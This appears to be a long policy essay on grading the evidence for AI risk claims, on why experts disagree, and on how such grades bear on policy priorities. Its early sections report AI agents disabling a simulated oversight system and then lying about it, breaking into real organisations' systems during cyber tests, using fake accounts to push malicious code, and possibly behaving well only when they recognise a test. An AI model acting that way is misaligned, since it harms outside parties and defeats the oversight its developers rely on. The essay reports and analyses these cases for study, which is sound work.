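The experiments on biological weapons use harmless stand-in tasks, and many have had few participants. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have the skills. IPCC authors would give only these two ratings, as with loss of control. They could be more confident that AI models can give novices relevant technical information faster than internet searches can, which is one step in the argument. Grading that step separately would show that the main uncertainty is whether the information is enough.

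In June, most of the evidence about AI agents came from laboratories. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. This is good evidence that models can behave this way, but only indirect evidence of how systems behave in real use. Agreement was medium because the two panels described the situation differently. Bengio and colleagues said that current systems did not consistently show such capabilities in deployment. The United Nations panel wrote that "evidence is accumulating" of agents violating instructions, although the example in its summary also came from laboratories.

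### How the grade for AI agents should change

New evidence appeared within weeks of the UN panel's report. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and METR published an investigation of the case in August. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, described a fourth.

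All four of Anthropic's cases happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. A model that attacks a real company under those conditions has certainly gone beyond what its operators wanted, but it is less clear whether it has violated an instruction, because the instructions described its environment incorrectly.

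The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

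Nine runs out of 43 is 21%. If the runs were independent, the margin of error would be roughly 11% to 35%. That range applies only to this model on this task with its cyber safeguards switched off, so it is very weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's agent would misbehave.

These cases would justify moving the claim about agents from "limited evidence, medium agreement" to "medium evidence, high agreement". The evidence is now direct, it involves models from more than one company, and investigators could read transcripts of what the models did. Agreement is high partly because the developers reported cases that embarrassed them. The evidence is still not robust, because all the cases come from cybersecurity tests, where testers ask models to break into computer systems.

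The grade for loss of control should change much less. The incidents show that models will sometimes act outside their limits, which is one step towards losing control, but not that people would be unable to regain it. UK AISI, for example, no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. IPCC authors would probably still report limited evidence and low agreement for the whole scenario, but raise the grade for the step in which models act outside their limits.

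One of Anthropic's four cases dates from January 2026, six months before the UN panel published its report. At that time the only record of it was in the company's own transcripts, where nobody had noticed it. Evidence from real systems was therefore scarce when the panel was writing partly because nobody had searched for it.

Anthropic's later searches also show how easily a search can miss incidents. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a fourth because it overlooked the set of transcripts that contained it. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

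Finding all four known incidents again is reassuring, but it isn't a strong test of the search. If the second scan detected only two-thirds of incidents, it would still find all four about 20% of the time ((2/3)^4). A stricter test would be to hide a few dozen made-up incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree on why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. This is an absence of consensus about what the evidence means. More runs of the same test wouldn't settle it, but a test that models can't distinguish from real use might.

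### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the case for it

Companies now publish their own risk assessments, and outside reviewers sometimes grade them. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had rated the same risk "very low" in February. Readers can't tell from these labels whether the estimate doubled or rose tenfold.

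Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

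This is similar to a GRADE panel accepting an estimate but rating its certainty as low. A news story that said only that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate but would leave out most of what METR found. How long the agreement lasts also depends on the reason for it. If the risk is low because models lack certain capabilities, the rating will need revising as soon as they gain them, even if nothing else changes.

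According to its contents list, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the models it covers are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four narrower claims support this one. They are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and tests of the finished models. Each narrower claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

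Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each argument would divide those odds by three. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 81 and the probability to about 1%. If they would all fail for the same reason, they count as a single argument, and the probability is 25%. One possible shared weakness is that models recognise tests and behave well in them, which could affect both the tests of the finished models and past experience. Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that this may be more common than the company believes.

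METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports three times in 2026, with different levels of access. Two of the reviews concern the risk from AI that automates research and development.

| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's rating | METR's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, May | The report and some non-public material | Very low | The report doesn't adequately support the rating |
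| Misalignment, October | Only the internal version of the report | Low | Probably right, but the evidence is inadequate |
| Automated research, November | A private version and extensive other data | Low | Right, but the models may have crossed an early-warning threshold |

In May, METR (2026) found the argument too weak for its conclusion. By November, it had much fuller access and could assess the risk more directly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A reviewer who sees only a company's report can check whether its conclusion follows from its premises, but needs the underlying data to check whether those premises are true.

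The terms of a review also affect how much readers can rely on it. Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review "relatively lightweight" and disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. The UN panel has disclosed less about how its own text changed during drafting. Even so, a company with a veto might block a harsher review, and the public might never hear of it.

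### Agreeing on what to study

Experts who can't agree on how large a risk is may still agree that it needs research. The second edition of the *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and lists priorities for AI safety research. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 with more than 100 participants from 13 countries, including academics, staff of government institutes, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei.

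The organisers began with a draft that drew on the *International AI Safety Report* and other lists of research priorities. They sent it to a steering committee and all participants, and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. They aimed to bring together "points of broad consensus". As with the two panels, the description of the process mentions no vote or consensus threshold.

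People with very different estimates can accept such a list. A researcher who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 25% and one who puts it at 1% may both want tests that models can't recognise as tests, the first to prevent a catastrophe and the second to show that the fear is exaggerated. Rival companies and countries can also agree, because some safety research gives little competitive advantage. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about aviation safety.

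The assessments also distinguish between areas that lack research and areas that lack action. They judge the science on AI-generated sexual abuse material "comparatively mature" and say that the main obstacles are standards and adoption, but managing groups of interacting AI agents is still a subject of basic research. A government could therefore fund studies on interacting agents and enforce known methods against AI-generated sexual abuse material.

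Agreement on a list of priorities is easier to reach than agreement about risks, and it commits people to less. Participants can add a topic without dropping another, and the policy summary covers seven areas with several priorities each. People who all endorse the list might still divide a fixed budget among those priorities in very different ways. Many participants also work in AI safety research and would benefit if governments spent more on it. A stricter test would be to ask each participant to divide 100 points among the priorities and publish the results.

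The document also makes claims about risk, but the organisers did not separately test agreement on them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that a major biological attack with the help of AI "may be possible within months or years". They also describe a "broad expectation in the scientific community" that hacking abilities like those of Mythos will spread, and in some cases cause disruption within months. The consensus in the title is about research priorities and may not extend to these forecasts.

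UK AISI labels individual points in its account of a San Diego meeting of a network of government bodies that evaluate AI. The participants reached consensus that evaluators should test whole AI systems and not just the models inside them. How to do that "remains an open question", and the participants did not reach consensus on how flexible the templates for evaluators' reports should be. These labels show which statements the participants agreed on, but not how strong the evidence is or how many participants took each side.

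## Why do experts disagree about AI risk, and when is their agreement evidence?

A government that reads "experts disagree" in an assessment still has to work out what would settle the disagreement. Sometimes a new study would. In other cases, the experts disagree despite having read the same studies, use the same word in different senses, or want different things.

### Four sources of disagreement

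| Source | Example | Could new data settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | One expert counts a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, and another counts only mass deaths | No, but a shared definition could |
| Evidence | One expert has seen test results that another hasn't | Yes, and so could sharing the existing results |
| Background theories | Both know the results, but one expects societies to absorb any new technology slowly | Sometimes, usually over years |
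| Values | Both expect the same job losses, but only one would accept them for faster growth | No |

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on the Lex Fridman Podcast, uses a similar division into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Background theories are the hardest of the four to deal with. They are general beliefs about how the world works that people use to interpret new data.

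In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri and colleagues apply part of this division to their own Delphi panel. They call the disagreement about who is vulnerable "largely empirical", because better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to which risks, and the disagreement about who is responsible "largely normative". For example, whether companies that supply computing power should be held responsible for harm caused by interacting AI agents depends on how much blame one assigns to distant causes.

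This interpretation seems right as a rough guide, but they didn't test it. Their definition of responsibility also covers capability and causal influence, which are partly factual, so data could settle some of that disagreement too.

### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. They describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and in a 2025 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

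The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Both groups counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if humanity went extinct, or if the world economy or population stayed below a very low level for at least a million years.

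The participants debated online for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
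| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

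Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. At the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as that group did. Definitions explain some of it, since the sceptics thought a disaster that kills 60% of people was ten times as likely as an existential catastrophe. But the two groups still disagreed widely about how likely the lesser disaster was.

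Much of the remaining disagreement looks like a difference in background theories. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see real systems behave dangerously.

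Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed, so the results don't show how common either view is. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, also recommended many of the concerned participants. It isn't unusual for an adversarial collaboration like this one to end without either side changing its mind. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

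### Which questions would have moved them

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by about 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers proposed about 250 and made forecasts on the most promising. For the event in each question, they estimated how likely it was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

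Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux by how much its answer would change a person's forecast on average. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened. If it doesn't happen, she has to lower her estimate to about 15.7%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her current 20% (0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7%). By Rosenberg and colleagues' standards, this is a good crux for someone in the concerned group.

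By the same arithmetic, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently assign more than a 10% chance to later holding an estimate of 1% or higher.

One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an evaluator made such a finding, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that happening.

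Other commonly discussed questions were almost useless. Learning whether US economic growth would average over 4% from 2023 to 2030 would not have changed the median estimate of the risk in either group. The median concerned participant gave a 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 20%. If AI did solve them, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would have stayed at about 0.1%, and the median concerned participant would have lowered theirs slightly. Even a big surprise about what AI can do may therefore leave the disagreement largely unchanged.

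The groups were also uncertain about different things. Many of the concerned group's best questions were about alignment research, while many of the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. A research programme that reassured one group might therefore not reassure the other.

Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed better questions. They also asked about each event separately, so the study doesn't show how much several surprises together would have changed people's views.

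### Tools and agents

Field looked for similar differences in a larger group. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

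| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that the risks were overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

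Field's results do not establish that experts form two separate camps. He drew his clusters from correlations between answers, including correlations as low as 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Opinions spread evenly from one extreme to the other could produce the same pattern. At least 20% of respondents also agreed with statements from both sides, since 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them.

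The least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety. For example, 63% of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which can't be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.)

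Field suggests that teaching researchers the basic concepts would be a good start. That would help if ignorance causes their lack of concern, but the lack of concern may have come first, since people who find the risk implausible have little reason to read about it. The sceptics in Rosenberg's project read the arguments at length and hardly changed their estimates. Field's figures for safety researchers also come from only about ten people, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

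### Economists who disagree about the same future

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) appears to be the source of the United Nations panel's finding that most disagreement about AI and productivity was among people considering the same scenario. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and about 400 members of the public forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050.

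The economists made one set of unconditional forecasts and others for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Their median forecast for annual growth up to 2030 was 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid.

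For some questions, participants also gave a low and a high estimate. Karger and colleagues used these estimates to divide the variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts.

| Part of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
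| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

Disagreement among the economists accounts for 16.4% of the total variance in their forecasts, and nearly all of it is about what AI would do to the economy. Most of the variance arises because the typical economist was very unsure. Disagreement accounts for more of the variance in longer forecasts. For the share of adults in the labour force, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 12% of the variance in forecasts for 2030 and 40% in forecasts for 2050.

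The 0.3% is low even though economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. The middle half of their estimates for the rapid scenario ranged from 7% to 20%. But they thought rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, so a 13-point difference in its probability changes expected growth by about 0.1 points. If they had expected it to raise growth to 30% a year, as some writers have suggested it might, the same difference would change the forecast by nearly 4 points.

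Karger and colleagues present their result as a challenge to Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". They acknowledge that two economists may picture different abilities when they read "rapid", in which case the method would record a dispute about AI as a dispute about economics.

The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides disagreement about which of the two is more likely. This probably matters little, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. An economist who gave slow progress a 17% chance and one who gave it 60% would differ by about a quarter of a point as a result. A bigger worry is that only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

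The survey also shows that people can share a forecast and still disagree about policy. The median economist expected more generous unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or the size of the labour force, yet 62% of economists supported it. They expected a job guarantee to bring more people into the labour force than any other policy on the list, but only 14% supported it, compared with 57% of the public. Some of that gap may reflect different beliefs about costs. The rest reflects differences in what people want from an economy, so better forecasts won't remove it.

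### When agreement supports a claim

Agreement is evidence for a claim only if experts would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Suppose 90% of a panel accept some claim about AI. If the organisers invited mainly people who already believed it, 90% might have accepted it even if it were false, so the result doesn't help us judge whether it is true.

Philosophers who write about consensus commonly ask whether the experts judged independently, whether they are competent on the question, and whether dissenters could speak and get an answer. Condorcet's jury theorem shows why independence and competence matter. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 100 of them instead copy the remaining person, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. If they judge independently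 but each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

When experts all lack knowledge of the same part of a problem, their agreement is weak evidence about that part. In Field's survey, the safety researchers knew more than other respondents about the theory of AI risk but somewhat less about machine-learning methods such as Markov random fields. Forecasting whether AI will help a novice cause a pandemic takes knowledge of biology as well as AI.

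Openness to dissent is harder to check from outside. Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, argues that a community needs places for criticism and must respond to it. An anonymous survey protects an employee who doubts their company's safety claims, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will respond to those doubts. One test is whether a panel can point to a finding it changed because somebody objected.

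A related literature asks what people should do when they disagree with someone as capable and well informed as they are. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that two rational people with the same prior probabilities must, under certain conditions, assign the same probability to a claim. The conditions are that their current probabilities for the claim and their rationality are common knowledge between them.

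The participants in the adversarial collaboration knew each other's forecasts and still ended at 0.12% and 20%, so at least one of Aumann's assumptions must have failed. The groups probably had different starting points, given how differently they thought about change and about intelligent species. Each side may also have doubted the other's reasoning.

Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. This agreement is more informative than agreement among 22 people from one side would be. The organisers chose the groups for their opposing views on AI risk, so they are less likely to share a mistake.

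### How many opinions are 272 experts?

Statisticians have a formula for how much shared mistakes reduce the value of a large panel. If n experts estimate the same quantity, and the errors of each pair correlate at r, the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from comparing two variances. If each expert's error has variance V, the average of n independent estimates has an error variance of V/n. A correlation of r between the experts' errors raises this to V(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent experts whose average would have the same variance.

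| Correlation of errors (r) | 30 experts count as | 272 experts count as | Limit for any number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 272 | None |
| 0.05 | 12.2 | 18.7 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the correlation r is 0.2, the 272 experts in the 2026 Delphi study would count as about five independent ones. Adding another 10,000 equally correlated experts would not raise the number above five, because the limit is 1/r. The risk with the fewest raters had 34, who would count as about 4.5, so having fewer raters would lose very little.

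Adding experts of a different kind strengthens the evidence more than adding more of the same kind. Suppose the 272 experts came from two equal groups, with errors correlated at 0.2 within each group and uncorrelated between groups. Together they would count as nearly ten independent experts.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Every expert's errors have the same variance.
- Every pair of experts has the same correlation.
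- The panel takes a simple average.
- The experts have no constant bias in common.

The last assumption is the most doubtful for AI risk. If everyone who studies a danger overestimates it by the same amount, adding experts will never reveal the error, whatever the formula gives. The 0.2 is only an illustration, because measuring r requires questions with known answers, and there are none for AI catastrophes. The ratings alone can't be used to estimate r either, since experts may agree simply because they are all correct.

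r is probably above zero, because experts read the same papers, watch what their colleagues think and, in a Delphi study, see each other's answers. For each group in the adversarial collaboration, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people that group trusted would change their minds. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 6% if respected alignment researchers changed their minds and at 32% if they didn't. The median sceptic would put it at 1% if superforecasters changed their minds and at 0.02% if they didn't.

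Rosenberg and colleagues think it is mostly reasonable to follow a trusted colleague who changes their mind, since that colleague has probably learned something. But people who merely follow add no new evidence, as in the later rounds of a Delphi study.

### When doubt is manufactured

Disagreement can also mislead. In 1964, the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Five years later, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". Tobacco companies paid for research and publicised scientists who questioned the link, so the dispute looked much more even to the public than the evidence justified.

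Dissenters can share errors just as a majority can. If 20 dissenting scientists depend on the same company for money and data, and their errors correlate at 0.5, their combined opinion is about as much evidence as that of two independent critics. A journalist who interviews one scientist from each side makes the two sides look equal, however many scientists each side has.

AI developers would gain if governments thought the harms of their products were uncertain, so it is reasonable to check who pays for research that finds no harm. But a conclusion isn't false because someone benefits from it, and plenty of doubt about AI catastrophe comes from people with no obvious stake. The superforecasters in the adversarial collaboration earned an hourly fee whatever they concluded. Many of the sceptics also considered their own low estimates worryingly high, which someone trying to play down the risk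 would not say.

Field compares scepticism about AI safety with the scepticism about climate science that delayed action on warming, though he adds that undue alarm could also do harm. The comparison fits some claims better than others. A company that denied that criminals use AI for scams would be disputing well-documented facts, as the tobacco companies did. But the evidence for the forecast that AI will cause human extinction is limited, so people would have grounds to doubt it even if no company had ever funded such doubt.

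Funding can also encourage concern about AI risk. Open Philanthropy, which has long treated AI risk as a priority, funded both the adversarial collaboration and the economic forecasts. Neither study's results simply favour that view, but readers should scrutinise funders who are worried about AI as closely as those who aren't.

The IPCC rates evidence and agreement separately, which helps readers avoid mistaking more critics for weaker evidence. Twenty new critics may lower the agreement rating for a claim, but authors should lower the evidence rating only if the critics produce a better study or find a flaw in the existing ones.

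## How should the grade of a claim affect its place among policy priorities?

A government can't rank its options by grade alone. A well-documented harm may be small or hard to prevent, while a poorly documented one may be enormous and cheap to guard against. In practice, a government chooses between measures, such as a reporting rule, a safety test or a ban. A simple way to value a measure is:

Net benefit = probability of the harm × loss if it happens × share of the loss the measure prevents − cost of the measure

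The grade of a claim mainly matters for the estimated probability of the risk. It shows how far the government can trust that estimate and whether more research is likely to change it.

### An example with three claims

Suppose a government is considering one measure against each of three harms. The losses and costs are in arbitrary units.

| | A: experts agree | B: insufficient evidence | C: experts disagree |
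|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harm | 90% | 2% (weight 2/3) or 26% (weight 1/3) | 1% (half the experts) or 25% (the other half) |
| Loss | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Share prevented | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cost | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Probability at which the measure breaks even | 40% | 10% | 3.3% |
| Net benefit of acting now | 2.5 | 0 | 2.9 or 0.65 |

The measure against A is worth 0.9 × 10 × 0.5 − 2 = 2.5. It would be worth taking at any probability above 40%, so another study is very unlikely to change the decision, and the government should act.

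For B, the weighted average of the two probabilities is 10%, where the measure breaks even, so acting now is worth 0 on average. If the government could learn the true probability first, it would act only if that probability was 26%, when the measure is worth 4.8. There is a one-in-three chance of this, so learning first is worth 1.6 on average. This gain of 1.6 is the value of information, the improvement a government can expect from answering a question before it decides. The gain comes entirely from the chance that the answer changes what the government does.

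Waiting may also make the measure less effective. If the delay halves the share prevented, the measure is worth only 0.9 when the answer is 26%, and learning first is worth 0.3. Studies are also rarely perfectly reliable. A study that gives the right answer 80% of the time would be worth 0.96 if it caused no delay. If its delay halved the share prevented, the study would be worth nothing, because the weakened measure would not be worth taking even after an alarming result. The government should study B first only if it can get a fairly reliable answer quickly.

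The value of the measure for C depends on the pooling rule. It is 2.9 under the arithmetic mean (13%), which ranks C above A, and about 0.65 under the geometric mean of the odds (about 5.5%), which ranks C below A. Both values are positive, so a government with 3 units to spend can pay for both A and C without choosing between the rules. The order matters only if it can't afford both.

### Acting first where experts agree

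Many people want governments to concentrate on harms like A. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises this position and quotes several people who hold it. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the most powerful AI models in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants new rules only once researchers understand the marginal risks of AI. Bommasani and 16 colleagues (2024) are more moderate and ask for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies.

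There are good arguments for giving priority to well-documented harms. These harms already have victims, and measures against them are less likely to be wasted. Bommasani argues that clear consensus would help governments prioritize feasible measures that research supports. In the *Singapore Consensus*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

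Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample of the harms. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily detect when a language model insults an ethnic group, but subtler prejudice in its choice of words is harder to find.

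Harms without precedent leave no record until they happen. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which made nine successful flights before exploding on its tenth. Those nine flights were weak evidence of safety, because even if each launch had a 10% chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed 39% of the time.

Casper and colleagues also point out that the 2024 article didn't disclose the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The article now states that several authors have unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers are entitled to know about such interests, but these interests don't weaken the argument about highly committal policies.

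Grades can also change while a government waits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed AI-enabled hacking among the risks with "unclear but growing" evidence, based on a January 2025 assessment. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues counted cybersecurity among the risks with robust empirical evidence. A government that acted only on established harms would have started work on AI-enabled hacking after criminals were already doing it.

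Requiring expert agreement before taking a measure makes most sense when the measure is expensive or hard to reverse. It makes less sense for the measure against C, which is cheap enough to be worth taking even if the probability is only 4%.

### Acting early on grave harms

The opposite position starts from the evidence dilemma, which is that acting early means relying on weak evidence, while waiting may mean acting too late. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful. The first edition of their report, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, says that waiting could "make mitigation impossible" if AI capabilities suddenly leap ahead.

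*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes a stronger case for acting early. It argues that many AI systems behave like other complex systems, in which a problem may become much harder to fix before there is clear evidence of it. Delay can then be "orders of magnitude costlier" than early action. In the example, waiting for an answer about B has no value once the delay reduces the share prevented from 0.3 to about 0.12.

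How much delay matters depends on the harm. A government that acts a year too late against AI-assisted scams fails to prevent roughly a year's worth of them, but it can still prevent later ones. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it, so the case for acting early is much stronger for harms from such models.

The precautionary principle, which is well established in European environmental law, is an attempt to turn this reasoning into a rule. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) gives three conditions for applying it:

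- There is scientific uncertainty about a potential harm.
- The harm would be serious or irreversible.
- Inaction carries a greater risk than proportionate preventive measures.

The third condition is the difficult one, because a government that lacks evidence about a harm can't easily compare the risk of inaction with anything. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises a similar objection in the debate about whether AI systems can suffer. People can't confidently apply the principle if they can't tell whether a probability is above or below the threshold for precaution. B has this problem because its two possible probabilities are on either side of 10%, where the measure breaks even.

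Another argument for precaution is that people can't list everything that might go wrong with a new technology. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) works out when this justifies choosing the safe option. Suppose a risky option is 2 units better than a safe one in the outcomes people have thought of, after weighting them. Outcomes nobody has thought of get a weight of 0.1, and in those the safe option is between 5 and 50 units better.

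A planner who maximises expected welfare can be sure of only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units from the safe option's advantage, too little to outweigh the 2 units. A planner who minimises the largest possible regret would count 0.1 × 50 = 5 units and choose the safe option. The argument from unknown dangers therefore still needs an assumption about how bad they could be, and there is little evidence to base one on.

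Caution also has a drawback that the principle tends to leave out, because people learn about a technology partly by building it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models this trade-off, in which restraint today preserves the option of stopping tomorrow if the technology proves too dangerous, but delays the benefits and some of the learning. The paper judges that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and researchers had learned a lot from building them.

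That judgement dates from June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It also relies on several years without a disaster, which can't show that the risk was small, just as *Challenger*'s first nine flights couldn't. But the point about learning is a good one, because much of the evidence in recent assessments comes from experiments on models that a pause in 2023 would have delayed.

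Early action is easiest to defend when the harm would be irreversible and the measure is cheap or easy to undo. Medical panels use similar reasoning when they strongly advise against a treatment on weak evidence because it might cause catastrophic harm.

### Starting with measures that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues try to resolve the dilemma by separating two kinds of rules. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation limits how they do it, for example by requiring them to assess and document risks. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because those rules would produce the missing evidence.

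They propose 15 measures, including registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents, protecting whistleblowers, and having independent outsiders assess risks. In February 2025, they judged that the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required independent assessments.

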